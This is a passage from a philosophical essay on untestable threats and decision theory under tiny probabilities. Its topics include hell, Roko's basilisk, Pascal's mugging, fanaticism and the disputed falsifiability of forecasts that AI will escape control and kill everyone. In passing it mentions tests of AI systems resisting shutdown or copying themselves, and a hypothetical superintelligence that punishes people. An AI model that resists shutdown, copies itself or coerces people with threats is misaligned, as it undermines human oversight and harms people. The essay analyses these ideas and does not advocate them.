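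Ann and Ben still disagree, and observation cannot settle the matter. They could argue about whether the doctrine is consistent, how many special assumptions it needs, and how similar claims have fared in the past. Nearly everyone is confident about the teapot for reasons like these. Such arguments might lead both of them to change their minds, but the fact that the doctrine is untestable would not.

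### The dispute over forecasts of AI catastrophe

The worry that AI could escape human control and kill everyone is much more common than worry about the basilisk, and critics have called it untestable. In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they wrote that they had expected a book with that title to be full of evidence, but it was not. They have a stake in the question because, as they acknowledge in their first sentence, people tell them that their own work will destroy the world.

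In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which shaped humans to spread their genes, yet humans use contraception. The critics answer that evolution could only select among whole genomes, while training adjusts a model's internal settings in fine detail. They think the strange behaviour of current models looks more like human failings than like the drives of an alien mind. They also point out that developers have made models safer by trial and correction, from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

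These objections are in tension with the essay's title. If steady progress on safety is evidence against the forecast, then the forecast can be tested, and the result counts against it. The critics could reply that the forecast's defenders refuse to accept this result. The defenders would then resemble Flew's explorer, but that complaint would be more about the defenders than about the forecast.

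A reader who liked the essay by Barnett and colleagues reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, and *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, on LessWrong, reprints it with objections inserted. The usual reply to the point about progress is that people will get only one try when it matters. Developers can correct a weak system that misbehaves, but not one strong enough to take over, so success with weak systems is little evidence of success with a strong one.

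Whether that is a fair reply depends on how likely a good safety record today would be if the danger were real, which people can argue about. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that powerful AI will turn out to be dangerous, and an 80% chance of a good record today if it will not. If dangerous systems would usually have given some sign by now, the chance of a good record might be only 20% if the danger is real, and seeing one should lower the person's estimate of the danger from 50% to 20%. If the danger would appear only in much stronger systems, a good record is equally likely either way and the estimate stays at 50%. Yudkowsky had been warning about a single try for years before the essay, so he did not invent the qualification to explain away the good results, unlike Flew's explorer, who thought of the invisible gardener only after nobody had appeared.

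This reply, that good behaviour today is no evidence of safety, also rules out treating bad behaviour as evidence of danger. If good behaviour is equally likely whether or not the danger is real, then bad behaviour must be too. Someone who cites a model's misbehaviour as a warning therefore has to accept good behaviour as at least slightly reassuring, though the two can differ in strength. If some kind of misbehaviour has a 20% chance of appearing when the danger is real and a 10% chance when it is not, seeing it doubles the odds of danger, while not seeing it lowers them by only a ninth.

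Critics had been asking for earlier predictions long before this exchange. They say that a prophet who announces that an asteroid will destroy the Earth should tell us where it will appear in the sky before we move into bunkers. Likewise, they argue, anyone who understands intelligence well enough to be 99% sure of catastrophe should be able to predict something surprising about AI before it happens.

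Defenders of these warnings answer that some of their predictions have already come true. They compare themselves to people who warned that a fire in a room would grow, heat the room and then kill the dog inside. The fire is growing, and many sceptics had expected it to go out. People who also expected it to grow but think the dog will survive have predicted the same events so far, though their optimism is just as untested as the warning.

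The defenders are right that evidence always compares one claim with another. If both sides give a probability of 0.9 to the arrival of much more capable AI, its arrival has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them, though it does count against people who gave it 0.1. But critics can reasonably reply that this doesn't make all theories equally testable, because a theory that permits anything has to spread its probability thinly. If a theory assigns 0.1 to each of ten possible results, and a rival assigned 0.5 to the one that happens, the result favors the rival by a factor of five, so forecasters who want credit for foresight have to make specific predictions.

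Some threats also go untested because testing them would be dangerous, not because anyone is evading a test. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that we should not directly test whether AI will cause human extinction unless we are already confident that it won't. Even gathering indirect evidence usually requires building powerful systems, which increases the risk if there is one. They therefore ask what a theoretical model would need to assess the claim that almost any goal, if an AI pursues it to the extreme, leads to human extinction.

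Kovarik and colleagues illustrate their method with a dispute over whether a rocket pointed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot help settle this, however accurate it is otherwise. Similarly, a useful model of extinction risk has to include outcomes that represent extinction, surroundings that the AI can take apart for its own purposes, and a way for it to get around restrictions, perhaps by acting through people. For a rigorous answer, experts must also be able to find a strategy for the AI and prove that it is close to the best possible. Some versions of poker are simple enough for this, but nothing in them could represent extinction. The real world meets the other requirements but is too complex to analyze this way. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the danger is real, but conclude that current scientific methods might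 be unable to detect it.

The charge of unfalsifiability is partly right about the most confident forecasts. Anyone who claims to be nearly certain of an outcome that nobody has seen needs very strong evidence, and analogies with evolution are not enough. The charge is much weaker against someone who puts the chance at 5% or 10%, or against the researchers who already test whether AI systems resist shutdown or copy themselves. None of those tests would help confirm the basilisk's motive to punish.

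### What it costs to withhold belief

William James wrote *The Will to Believe* partly as an answer to Clifford. He observed that we want both to hold true beliefs and to avoid false ones. A person who never believes anything without proof avoids many errors but may miss important truths. James compared Clifford's advice to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever to avoid being wounded. James thinks we may let our feelings settle a choice if it is momentous, we cannot postpone it, the evidence does not decide it, and both options seem live to us.

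If hell is real and only faith saves people from it, then those who suspend judgment go there with the unbelievers, so Clifford cannot claim that his rule is always the safe choice. But James argues in his essay only that people may believe, not that someone who sees neither threat as a real possibility ought to start taking them seriously.

James also discussed cases where believing something helps to make it true. If you wait for proof that somebody likes you before you are friendly to them, they may never come to like you. Belief in the basilisk could also help make it real, since believers may hurry to build it, but in that case the effect is a reason to withhold belief.

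More recent critics of Clifford have found other exceptions. Pasnau (2018), in *Belief in a Fallen World*, notes that if the fate of the planet depended on your believing some convenient falsehood, you ought to believe it if you could. He also mentions a student who turned down an invitation to study philosophy because she did not want to endanger her Christian faith. Clifford would have been appalled, but Pasnau thinks her attitude might be defensible if belief in God has a value of its own, whatever the evidence.

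However, Pasnau limits his argument to full belief, meaning commitment to the truth of a claim, and suspects that something closer to Clifford's rule is right for credences. Even if the student may go on believing, her reasons do not entitle her to raise the probability of God in a calculation like Pascal's, because wanting a claim to be true, or fearing that it is, does not change the likelihood ratio.

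### Precaution without belief

Sceptics tend to remember Clifford's rule against believing anything on insufficient evidence and forget what his shipowner did wrong. The shipowner dismissed a danger without proof that his ship was safe, because taking the danger seriously would have been expensive. By Clifford's standard, a confident belief that there is no hell needs evidence too, and people who have never thought about the question have no more right to that confidence than the shipowner had to his. They can still say that they do not believe in hell, which commits them to much less.

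The shipowner also did not need to believe that the ship would sink to have reason to overhaul her. Suppose an overhaul cost £500, the ship was worth £20,000, and there was a 5% chance of losing her. The expected loss was £1,000 in money alone, so he should have paid for the overhaul even though she would probably have arrived safely. Clifford writes in the same essay that it is often our duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not justify belief, partly because acting can bring in better evidence.

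Clifford, Russell and Flew give good reasons not to believe in hell or the basilisk merely because nobody has refuted them. They do not show that these threats deserve no attention. That conclusion also requires a rule that people should take no precautions against things they do not believe in, and nobody could follow such a rule for long, since most people who wear seat belts do not believe they are about to crash.

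But the shipowner's case was much easier than either of these. He had specific grounds for doubt, he could have had the hull inspected, and new timbers would have made the ship safer on any view of how ships work. Nobody can inspect hell, and a conversion that would protect a person under one doctrine would endanger them under another. With the basilisk, complying with the threat makes the danger more likely. The comparison supports some reading and thought about whether there are specific grounds for worry, since that takes little effort and could change the answer, but it doesn't support obeying either threat.

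The untestability of hell also leaves Ann's credence at 1 in 100 and Ben's at 1 in 1,000,000, since neither can expect an observation that would bring their credences closer together. Ben may feel entitled to forget the matter and Ann may not, even though hell is equally untestable for both of them. To ignore the threat altogether, a person needs an argument for a very low starting credence or a reason to disregard low credences even when the stakes are enormous.

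## Whether enormous stakes can make up for a tiny probability

Ben gives hell a credence of 1 in 1,000,000, but he can't simply dismiss that as too small to matter. If hell would be a billion times as bad for him as a lifetime of unwanted religious observance, and observance would save him from it, expected value favours observance by a factor of a thousand. If hell is endless, expected value favours observance at any credence above zero. Many people suspect that something is wrong with this calculation, and philosophers have looked for the error mostly through a thought experiment about a robbery.

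### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) tells the story as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to bring Pascal ten times the contents of his wallet tomorrow if he hands it over now. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will do so. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, which should be a good deal at those odds, but Pascal replies that he is much less likely to receive 20,000 livres than 100.

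The mugger then claims to have magic powers from the "Seventh Dimension". He asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in return. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

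Pascal was safe while his doubts increased with the size of the promises. He lost his wallet because he assigned the same probability to every promise the mugger might make, which let the mugger choose one large enough to outweigh it. The mugger also says that his powers are finite, so the many objections to Pascal's wager that rely on the odd behaviour of infinity would not have helped.

The name comes from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a mugger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the Matrix (the simulated world of the film) to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. The number 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion levels high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

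Yudkowsky chose this number because it is enormous but takes only a few symbols to write. A standard way to formalize Occam's razor gives a hypothesis a starting probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Magic powers from outside the universe might need a very long program. But even a million bits would only lower the probability to about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰, and multiplying that by 3↑↑↑↑3 still leaves an unimaginably large number of expected deaths. Adding another arrow lengthens the program by only a few bits but makes the threat incomparably larger, so the threatened harm grows much faster than the probability shrinks.

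Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay the mugger, and wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality. He worried about an AI that followed the calculation literally, because it would have no instinct to dismiss the threat. One commenter added that if you take such threats seriously, anyone can control you by making up a big enough number.

### A chain of good trades

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) argues that it is much harder than it looks to maintain that nobody should give up something certain for a minute chance of something better, however much better it is. Wilkinson imagines a donor whose $2,000 would certainly save one person from malaria, but could instead fund research with a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. According to fanaticism, funding the research is better, and so is taking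 a tiny chance of a finite benefit, provided the benefit is large enough.

Wilkinson begins with one life saved for certain. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better, since the extra risk is one in a million. If so, it seems better still to reduce the probability again by the same proportion to save vastly more lives, and so on. After about 14 million of these trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If every trade was an improvement, the last gamble must be better than saving one life for certain.

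Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a dying man who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives him ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives him a hundred years with a probability of 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the man has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

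The man can respond in three ways. He can accept the last ticket, which is fanaticism, or what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. He can refuse one of the trades, which means that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, would make up for a tiny extra risk. Or he can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C would pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the ticket they started with.

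Beckstead and Thomas note that the same problem arises for suffering, which is what hell and the basilisk threaten. A 99.9% chance of ten years of torture seems worse than one year for certain, and a 99.8% chance of a hundred years seems worse again. After enough such steps, one chance in 10²¹ of a long enough torture is worse than a certain year of it. Anyone who accepts every step should agree to a year of torture, and certainly to the loss of a wallet, to avoid that chance.

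Wilkinson's most elaborate argument concerns events that a choice cannot affect. In the example, a person would rather save one life for certain than take a tiny chance of saving a vast number. This person is so unsure how much happiness and misery there was in the ancient Indus Valley that even extreme totals have some probability. That unknown amount is part of the world's total value whichever option the person chooses. Saving one life barely changes the chance that the world's total reaches any particular level, while the long shot adds a little to that chance at every level. If the uncertainty is wide enough, the long shot gives the total at least as good a chance of reaching every level as the safe option does, and a better chance of reaching some, so it is hard to deny that the long shot is better. But if archaeologists discovered exactly how much happiness and misery there was, the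 person would go back to preferring the safe option, whatever the amount. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded by this argument. He shows that the general principles behind it and a related argument by Beckstead and Thomas also conflict with fanaticism, although restricted versions of those principles support it. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues from weaker assumptions that nobody can satisfy the intuition against fanaticism in every case. Both rejecting and accepting fanaticism therefore seem to have real drawbacks.

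### What a fanatic would do about hell and the basilisk

A fanatic who prefers a tiny chance of a huge finite prize to a guaranteed smaller one must prefer the same chance of an infinite prize even more. Beckstead and Thomas call the result infinity obsession. For threats, it means that any chance of endless torture is worse than any finite harm, even a certain one. A fanatic who thinks there is a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an eternal hell should therefore worry more about hell than about a basilisk that is certain to come and torture people for a trillion years.

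The basilisk's torture could be endless too, though. The research in Wilkinson's example is about computing with positronium, a form of matter, in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, such a computer could run happy minds forever, and presumably tormented ones too. For most purposes nobody needs to consider this, but a fanatic would have to compare the two chances of endless torture, however small. It would make no difference that one punishment was milder, or that obeying one threat would ruin the fanatic's life.

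Fanaticism also has trouble with some gambles whose prizes are all finite. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and a fanatic would swap any winnings for another go. Beckstead and Thomas show that every version of fanaticism leads to gambles like this unless it violates an even more basic principle.

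People who doubt fanaticism may still have to act on it. Some philosophers treat uncertainty about which moral theory is right like any other uncertainty, weighting each theory's values by its probability. On this approach, someone who is 99% sure that fanaticism is wrong multiplies the enormous stakes by 0.01, which leaves them enormous. Beckstead and Thomas think this may be a reason to reject the approach. A person could instead follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true.

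In a more recent paper, *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson raises a different problem for relying on expected value alone. He argues that our evidence plausibly supports such a wide spread of possible futures that the expected value of humanity's future is undefined, much as infinity minus infinity is. Expected value theory would then never rank any real option above another, so it would give us no reason to pay the mugger.

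The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a more relaxed conclusion in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas. He thinks decision theory fails when the values are huge, and that people can then do without it, as they did for most of history, without being irrational. Most sensible people would probably treat the mugger this way. But Ben would still need some kind of rule to decide whether decision theory works for a credence of 1 in 1,000,000 in hell.

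### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

The simplest rule is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 to deal with the St Petersburg gamble, and the philosopher Bradley Monton, who defended it in 2019, named it Nicolausian discounting. In a December 2025 blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives three cut-offs: around 1 in 100,000, recommended by the eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet; 1 in 1,000,000, recommended by the twentieth-century mathematician Émile Borel; and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 2 quadrillion, which Monton uses. Thorstad mistakenly calls Monton's paper a defence of fanaticism, when Monton argues for discounting as a way to avoid it.

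The table applies these cut-offs to some of the illustrative figures from earlier sections.

| Threat | Credence | Condorcet | Borel | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hell, with a sceptic's figures | 1 in 4,000 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The basilisk, if it has a 1 in 100 chance of a motive | 1 in 70,000 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The basilisk, if it has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a motive | 1 in 700 million | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
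| Bostrom's mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

Monton's cut-off is so low that it excludes Bostrom's mugger and very little else. The other two would exclude the basilisk for a reader who takes the problem of bluffing seriously, but would not exclude hell for anyone who finds Sampson's evidence even slightly persuasive.

Monton's main argument is that people live only once. Over a very large number of similar gambles, the average result comes close to the expected value. That is a good reason to maximize expected value if you will face that many gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect a one in a quadrillion chance to succeed. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because a vast number of people make choices and some of their long shots will succeed. His reply works better for Sampson's missionaries than for a person worried about their own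 damnation, because that person has only one soul at stake.

Cut-offs work badly for risks that people run repeatedly. Thorstad quotes figures from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that put the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive at about one in a million. A driver who ignored every risk of that size would never wear a seat belt, but over 500,000 miles the risk would add up to about 1 in 1,000. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats wearing a seat belt as a policy for reducing this larger risk, and concludes that the example does not justify large sacrifices for a single one in a million chance. Belief in hell or obedience to the basilisk is closer to the single gamble, since the risk of damnation does not add up over repeated occasions as the risk of driving does.

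The effect of a cut-off also depends on how finely people divide the possibilities. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an endless hell might divide that probability equally among 200 sects' accounts of who goes there. Each account then has a probability of 1 in 2,000,000, so under Borel's rule the person ignores them all, even though hell is no less likely than before.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a version called tail discounting that avoids this. For threats, it adds up the probabilities of every outcome at least as bad as the one in question, and ignores that outcome, except to break ties, if the sum is below the cut-off. The 200 hells would then count together as 1 in 10,000. But a tiny change near the cut-off still matters far too much. If the cut-off is one in a million and a person's credence in endless torture rises from 0.9 in a million to 1.1 in a million, they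 go from ignoring it to letting it outweigh everything else. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule leads either to verdicts much like those of fanaticism or to circular preferences, and that letting the cut-off vary with the situation doesn't help.

These objections don't justify dismissing the broader worry about AI. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly reduce the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. If that is right, a single donor who gives $1,000 reduces it by only about 1 in 100 billion, which is well below Borel's cut-off. Kosonen therefore thinks we should consider the combined effect of many donors. Defenders of the basilisk could make the same argument, but combining their donations would not make the machine any more likely to have a motive for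 punishing people.

### Limiting how bad an outcome can be

Another way to refuse one of the devil's trades is to hold that value has a limit, a view philosophers and economists call bounded utility. If each extra year of torture adds less to the total badness, and that total never passes some limit, then the mugger can't make up for a lower probability with a bigger number.

Suppose the badness of *t* years of torture is

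*B* × *t* / (*t* + 100),

where *B* is the limit. A hundred years is half as bad as torture can possibly be, 10,000 years is 99% as bad, and eternity reaches the limit. Let *B* be a million times as bad as the cost of obeying the threat, and assume that obeying would remove the danger. Then Ann, with her credence of 1 in 100 in hell, faces an expected loss 10,000 times the cost of obeying, and Ben, with his 1 in 1,000,000, faces one exactly equal to it. In general, a person can refuse to obey whenever their credence is below the cost of obeying divided by *B*.

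This rule takes away most of hell's advantage over the basilisk. A machine that tortured people for 10,000 years would be 99% as bad as an eternal hell, so a person choosing which to worry about would have to decide almost entirely on their probabilities. That seems sensible. It also means that appealing to eternity can no longer make up for a doctrine's weak support.

But a person who followed the formula would choose a 99% chance of eternal torture, with a 1% chance of escape, over 10,000 years of torture for certain. With these numbers, the first option has an expected badness of 0.99 × *B*, and the second has slightly more. Changing the formula would only move this dreadful result to other numbers. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on badness for this sort of reason, since another year of a terrible life doesn't seem to matter less just because many others came before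 it.

A limit on the total value of the world also makes the value of helping people today depend, oddly, on remote events. If enough people had suffered in distant galaxies long ago, the total would already be close to the limit, and saving millions of people from torture today would add almost no value. Wilkinson objects that people should not have to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do now.

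Nobody has a principled way to choose *B*, either. Ben can ignore the threat of hell if he sets *B* at a thousand times what he would lose by obeying, but not if he sets it at a billion times. People will be tempted to decide first whether to worry and then pick a limit that justifies their decision.

### Doubting a threat more as its stakes rise

Pascal's first reaction in Bostrom's dialogue was to trust the mugger less as the promises grew. Some mathematics supports this. Let P(*N*) be a person's credence that exactly *N* people are at stake. The credences for all values of *N* can't add up to more than 1, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. So P(*N*) has to be smaller than 1/*N* for most large numbers. But it could still be larger for a few special ones, and a mugger would naturally pick a number that is easy to describe, such as 3↑↑↑↑3.

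In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for doubt that applies to those numbers too. If one person's choice decides the fate of *N* others, very few people in that world are making such a choice. A person should therefore start with a probability of about 1/*N* of being the one who chooses. This reduction, now known as the leverage penalty, exactly offsets the stakes, because *N* lives multiplied by 1/*N* is one life, however large *N* is.

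Even with the leverage penalty, paying the mugger five dollars to save an expected one life would be a bargain, so the penalty alone can't justify refusing him. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky combined this penalty with the one for complexity, which already makes magic powers from outside the universe unlikely. He wasn't satisfied with the combination, but he could see no better candidate for a starting probability.

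He worried about what happens when someone gets good evidence. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. Then he snaps his fingers, and a giant silhouette appears in the sky. If the listener's credence started below one in a googolplex, even evidence with a likelihood ratio of a trillion trillion would make no noticeable difference, and the listener would have to keep believing the offer was bogus. For the same reason, someone who applied the penalty strictly would reject a well-tested theory of physics if it implied that people today could affect a vast number of others.

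Hanson's version leads to slightly different behaviour. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of a million, the expected number of lives rises from one to a million (before any penalty for complexity). The listener should then probably pay the five dollars, while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky found this an odd state of mind. One advantage of Hanson's version is that the mugger can gain nothing by naming a bigger number and has to produce better evidence.

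The penalty protects much less against the threats discussed here. Both hell and the basilisk threaten the person who hears about them, so *N* is about one and there is nothing to discount, however long the torture lasts. A missionary who might save a thousand people would face a penalty of only about a thousand. Someone could count centuries of experience instead of people, and argue that very few centuries contain a choice that settles everything after it. But that would give an eternal hell a starting probability of zero, which no evidence could raise.

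*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the most promising reason to keep your wallet is extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It concedes that lowering your credence as the stakes rise would still allow some long shots. This approach is appealing for claims that someone has inflated to win an argument. It is less fair to a religion whose followers taught that hell was eternal long before anyone calculated expected values, though a sceptic could answer that preachers had their own reasons to make the threat as large as possible.

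### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related argument about charities in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). A claim that a charity does a thousand times as much good as usual is only an estimate, and rough estimates of extraordinary things are usually wrong. Karnofsky therefore combines the estimate with what he would have expected before seeing it, weighting each by its precision.

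If both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the value expected beforehand is 0, the adjusted value is

estimate × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the values expected beforehand and *e* is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. A standard deviation measures how widely values typically spread around their average. With *s* = 1, the results are:

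| Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 |

If the error grows with the estimate, as it does when people multiply guesses, a larger estimate should have less influence. The precise estimate of 1,000 in the last row should still have a lot of influence. An astronomer who has measured a comet's path can make an estimate that precise, but someone who has multiplied six guesses about a future machine's motives can't, and neither can someone who calculates how bad hell would be.

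However, the adjusted value in the third row is so low mainly because of the bell curve. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance beforehand that the true value is 1,000 or more is less than 1 in 10²¹⁷⁰⁰⁰, so the calculation assumes from the start that nothing so important exists. If a person instead allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true value is 1,000, and otherwise uses the same curve, the same rough estimate gives an adjusted value of about 1.6, more than a thousand times higher.

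A believer will say that hell is an exception the bell curve leaves out, and that experience with charities shows nothing about the afterlife. A defender of the basilisk could say the same about superintelligence. The curve can't prove either of them wrong. But Karnofsky's adjustment does show that a person can't simply treat a shaky estimate as the expected value when making a decision.

### Whether a credible 1% is enough

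Thorstad's December 2025 post is mainly about arguments for preventing human extinction. Some of those arguments depend on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad had argued that the case for this hypothesis was weak. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replied that it didn't need to be strong, because if a credible model implies extremely high stakes, even a 1% chance that it is right makes the stakes high in expectation.

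Thorstad calls this the nontrivial probability gambit, because in his view it assigns a substantial probability to a surprising claim without offering new evidence. He compares it to a "naming game" that anyone can play. In the "time of carols", for example, someone ties up everyone in the future and forces them to listen to Christmas carols forever. Thorstad would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless strong claims about the distant future, and most of them contradict each other, so nearly all must have very low probabilities. He concludes that such a claim starts with a trivial probability and needs an argument to raise it.

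He also thinks people can't use the gambit over and over. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a 1 in 10,000 chance to an estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people. On those figures, reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would save an expected 10²⁸ lives. If the argument needed a dozen further claims, each with an independent probability of 1%, the expected number of lives saved would fall to 10,000. With three more such claims, it would fall to a hundredth of a life.

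Chappell answered in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He had been explaining how expected value works, and the 1% was an illustration for readers who already found the hypothesis that plausible. In an earlier paper, Thorstad had called the hypothesis "probably false" and treated this as a problem for the argument, although a claim can be probably false and still matter a great deal. Chappell also denied that the time of carols was remotely as credible as the time of perils. Another commenter thought the real dispute was about how much credence the hypothesis deserved, and would side with Chappell against anyone who put it below 1 in 10,000.

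Chappell's logic seems right. A 1% chance of a catastrophe is plainly worth attention, and calling it improbable doesn't justify ignoring it. But Thorstad is right that somebody has to justify the 1%. His starting probability of "trivial" is less precise than it sounds, because it depends on how specific a claim is and which alternatives people count. The claim that the future will contain more people than the present is also about the distant future, but nobody would give it a starting probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

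By this standard, an afterlife with some kind of punishment is a fairly unspecific idea. An endless hell for people who chose the wrong religion is much more specific, and the basilisk is more specific still. Chappell's point would apply to the basilisk if someone had a credible argument for a 1% chance that a superintelligence would punish people for not having helped to build it. Roko's argument cannot justify that probability without a solution to the problem of bluffing, and making the punishment larger would not help solve it.

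## Whether opposite threats cancel out

The French philosopher Denis Diderot dismissed Pascal's wager by remarking that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". Pasternack notes that Voltaire raised a similar objection at about the same time. If a tiny chance of a God who saves only Christians is reason enough to become a Christian, then a tiny chance of a God who saves only Muslims is reason enough to become a Muslim, and nobody can do both. The same objection applies to threats from AI, because one future AI might punish people for failing to help build it, while another might punish them for helping.

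Craig Duncan (2018), in a chapter subtitled *A Defeat, Then a Resurrection*, examines when opposite threats from gods cancel out, so that people can ignore them all. His result also applies to the basilisk.

### From two gods to three

Duncan starts with a god who saves only Christians and a god who saves only Muslims. In his tables, everyone else ceases to exist at death, so there is no hell. The entry "finite" stands for any ordinary amount of value, which can differ from cell to cell.

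| | Christians' god exists | Muslims' god exists | No god | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become a Christian | ∞ | finite | finite | ∞ |
| Become a Muslim | finite | ∞ | finite | ∞ |
| Become neither | finite | finite | finite | finite |

Diderot was right that Pascal's wager gives no reason to choose Christianity over Islam, or the reverse. But this doesn't help unbelievers, because either religion is still infinitely better than none. They could add a generous god who saves everybody, which would make the expected value of unbelief infinite as well. But a Christian or a Muslim would then be saved in two of the possible cases, and an unbeliever in only one.

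Unbelievers can make the table symmetrical by adding a god who saves sceptics and annihilates believers. They only have to give this god a probability above zero, which doesn't require believing in it. Every row then contains one infinite reward, so the table provides no basis for choosing between them. *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, by Jackson and Rogers, describes a version without a god, called Atheism+, in which undiscovered laws of nature give atheists eternal pleasure after death and believers eternal pain. Once a table includes both endless pleasure and endless pain, each expected value becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

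Duncan calls this the ambitious form of the many-gods objection because, on this version, any chance at all of a god who rewards sceptics is enough to defeat Pascal's argument.

### Two lottery tickets

Duncan describes an urn with a million balls, one white and the rest black. A ticket called SAFE BET pays a million dollars if someone draws a black ball, and one called LONG SHOT pays the same if the ball is white. Everyone would choose SAFE BET. Duncan then changes the prize to infinite happiness. Both tickets now have an infinite expected value, so comparing expected values gives no reason to prefer either one, but SAFE BET is obviously still better.

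Any repair that makes probability matter when comparing the tickets will also make it matter when comparing the gods, so the ambitious objection fails. A god who rewards sceptics cancels out the gods who reward believers only if he is about as probable as they are.

Expected value reasoning needs some repair to handle infinite rewards, whatever people think of religion. Jackson and Rogers discuss an objection by Antony Duff and Alan Hájek that even tying your shoe has infinite expected value on Pascal's assumptions, because it has some chance of eventually leading you to believe in God. George Schlesinger and Jeff Jordan proposed an extra rule that if every option has infinite expected value, you should choose the one most likely to produce the infinite reward.

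That rule ignores how good each reward is. Jackson and Rogers suggest comparing the options over longer and longer periods and tracking the ratio of their values. A heaven worth 100 units of happiness a day is 100 times as good as one worth 1 unit a day, however long both last. Jackson and Rogers also multiply each amount by the person's credence, so SAFE BET beats LONG SHOT.

Their example is a man called Peter who must choose among eight simplified worldviews. He gives atheism a credence of 0.5, and over one year it is the best choice. Over 10,000 years, Buddhism and an afterlife loosely based on Plato's *Republic* tie for first place. After 100 trillion years, Buddhism is ahead. Eventually only the worldviews with endless rewards or punishments matter. One of these is universalism, which favours none of his choices. The other four are:

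| Worldview | Peter's credence | Yearly reward for believers | Yearly suffering for others | Expected yearly gain from choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam | 0.03 | 10 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Mormonism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Hinduism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Christianity | 0.01 | 10 | 20 | 0.3 |

The last column shows the credence multiplied by the gap between the reward and the suffering. With these invented figures, Peter should choose Islam, though the two would tie if his credence in Christianity tripled. Rival gods do not cancel out here, because Peter considers some of them more probable, or harsher, than others. Atheism+ could go in the same table, and Jackson and Rogers accept that anyone who finds it probable enough should remain an atheist. They think that for most people some religion will score higher.

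### How small a difference matters

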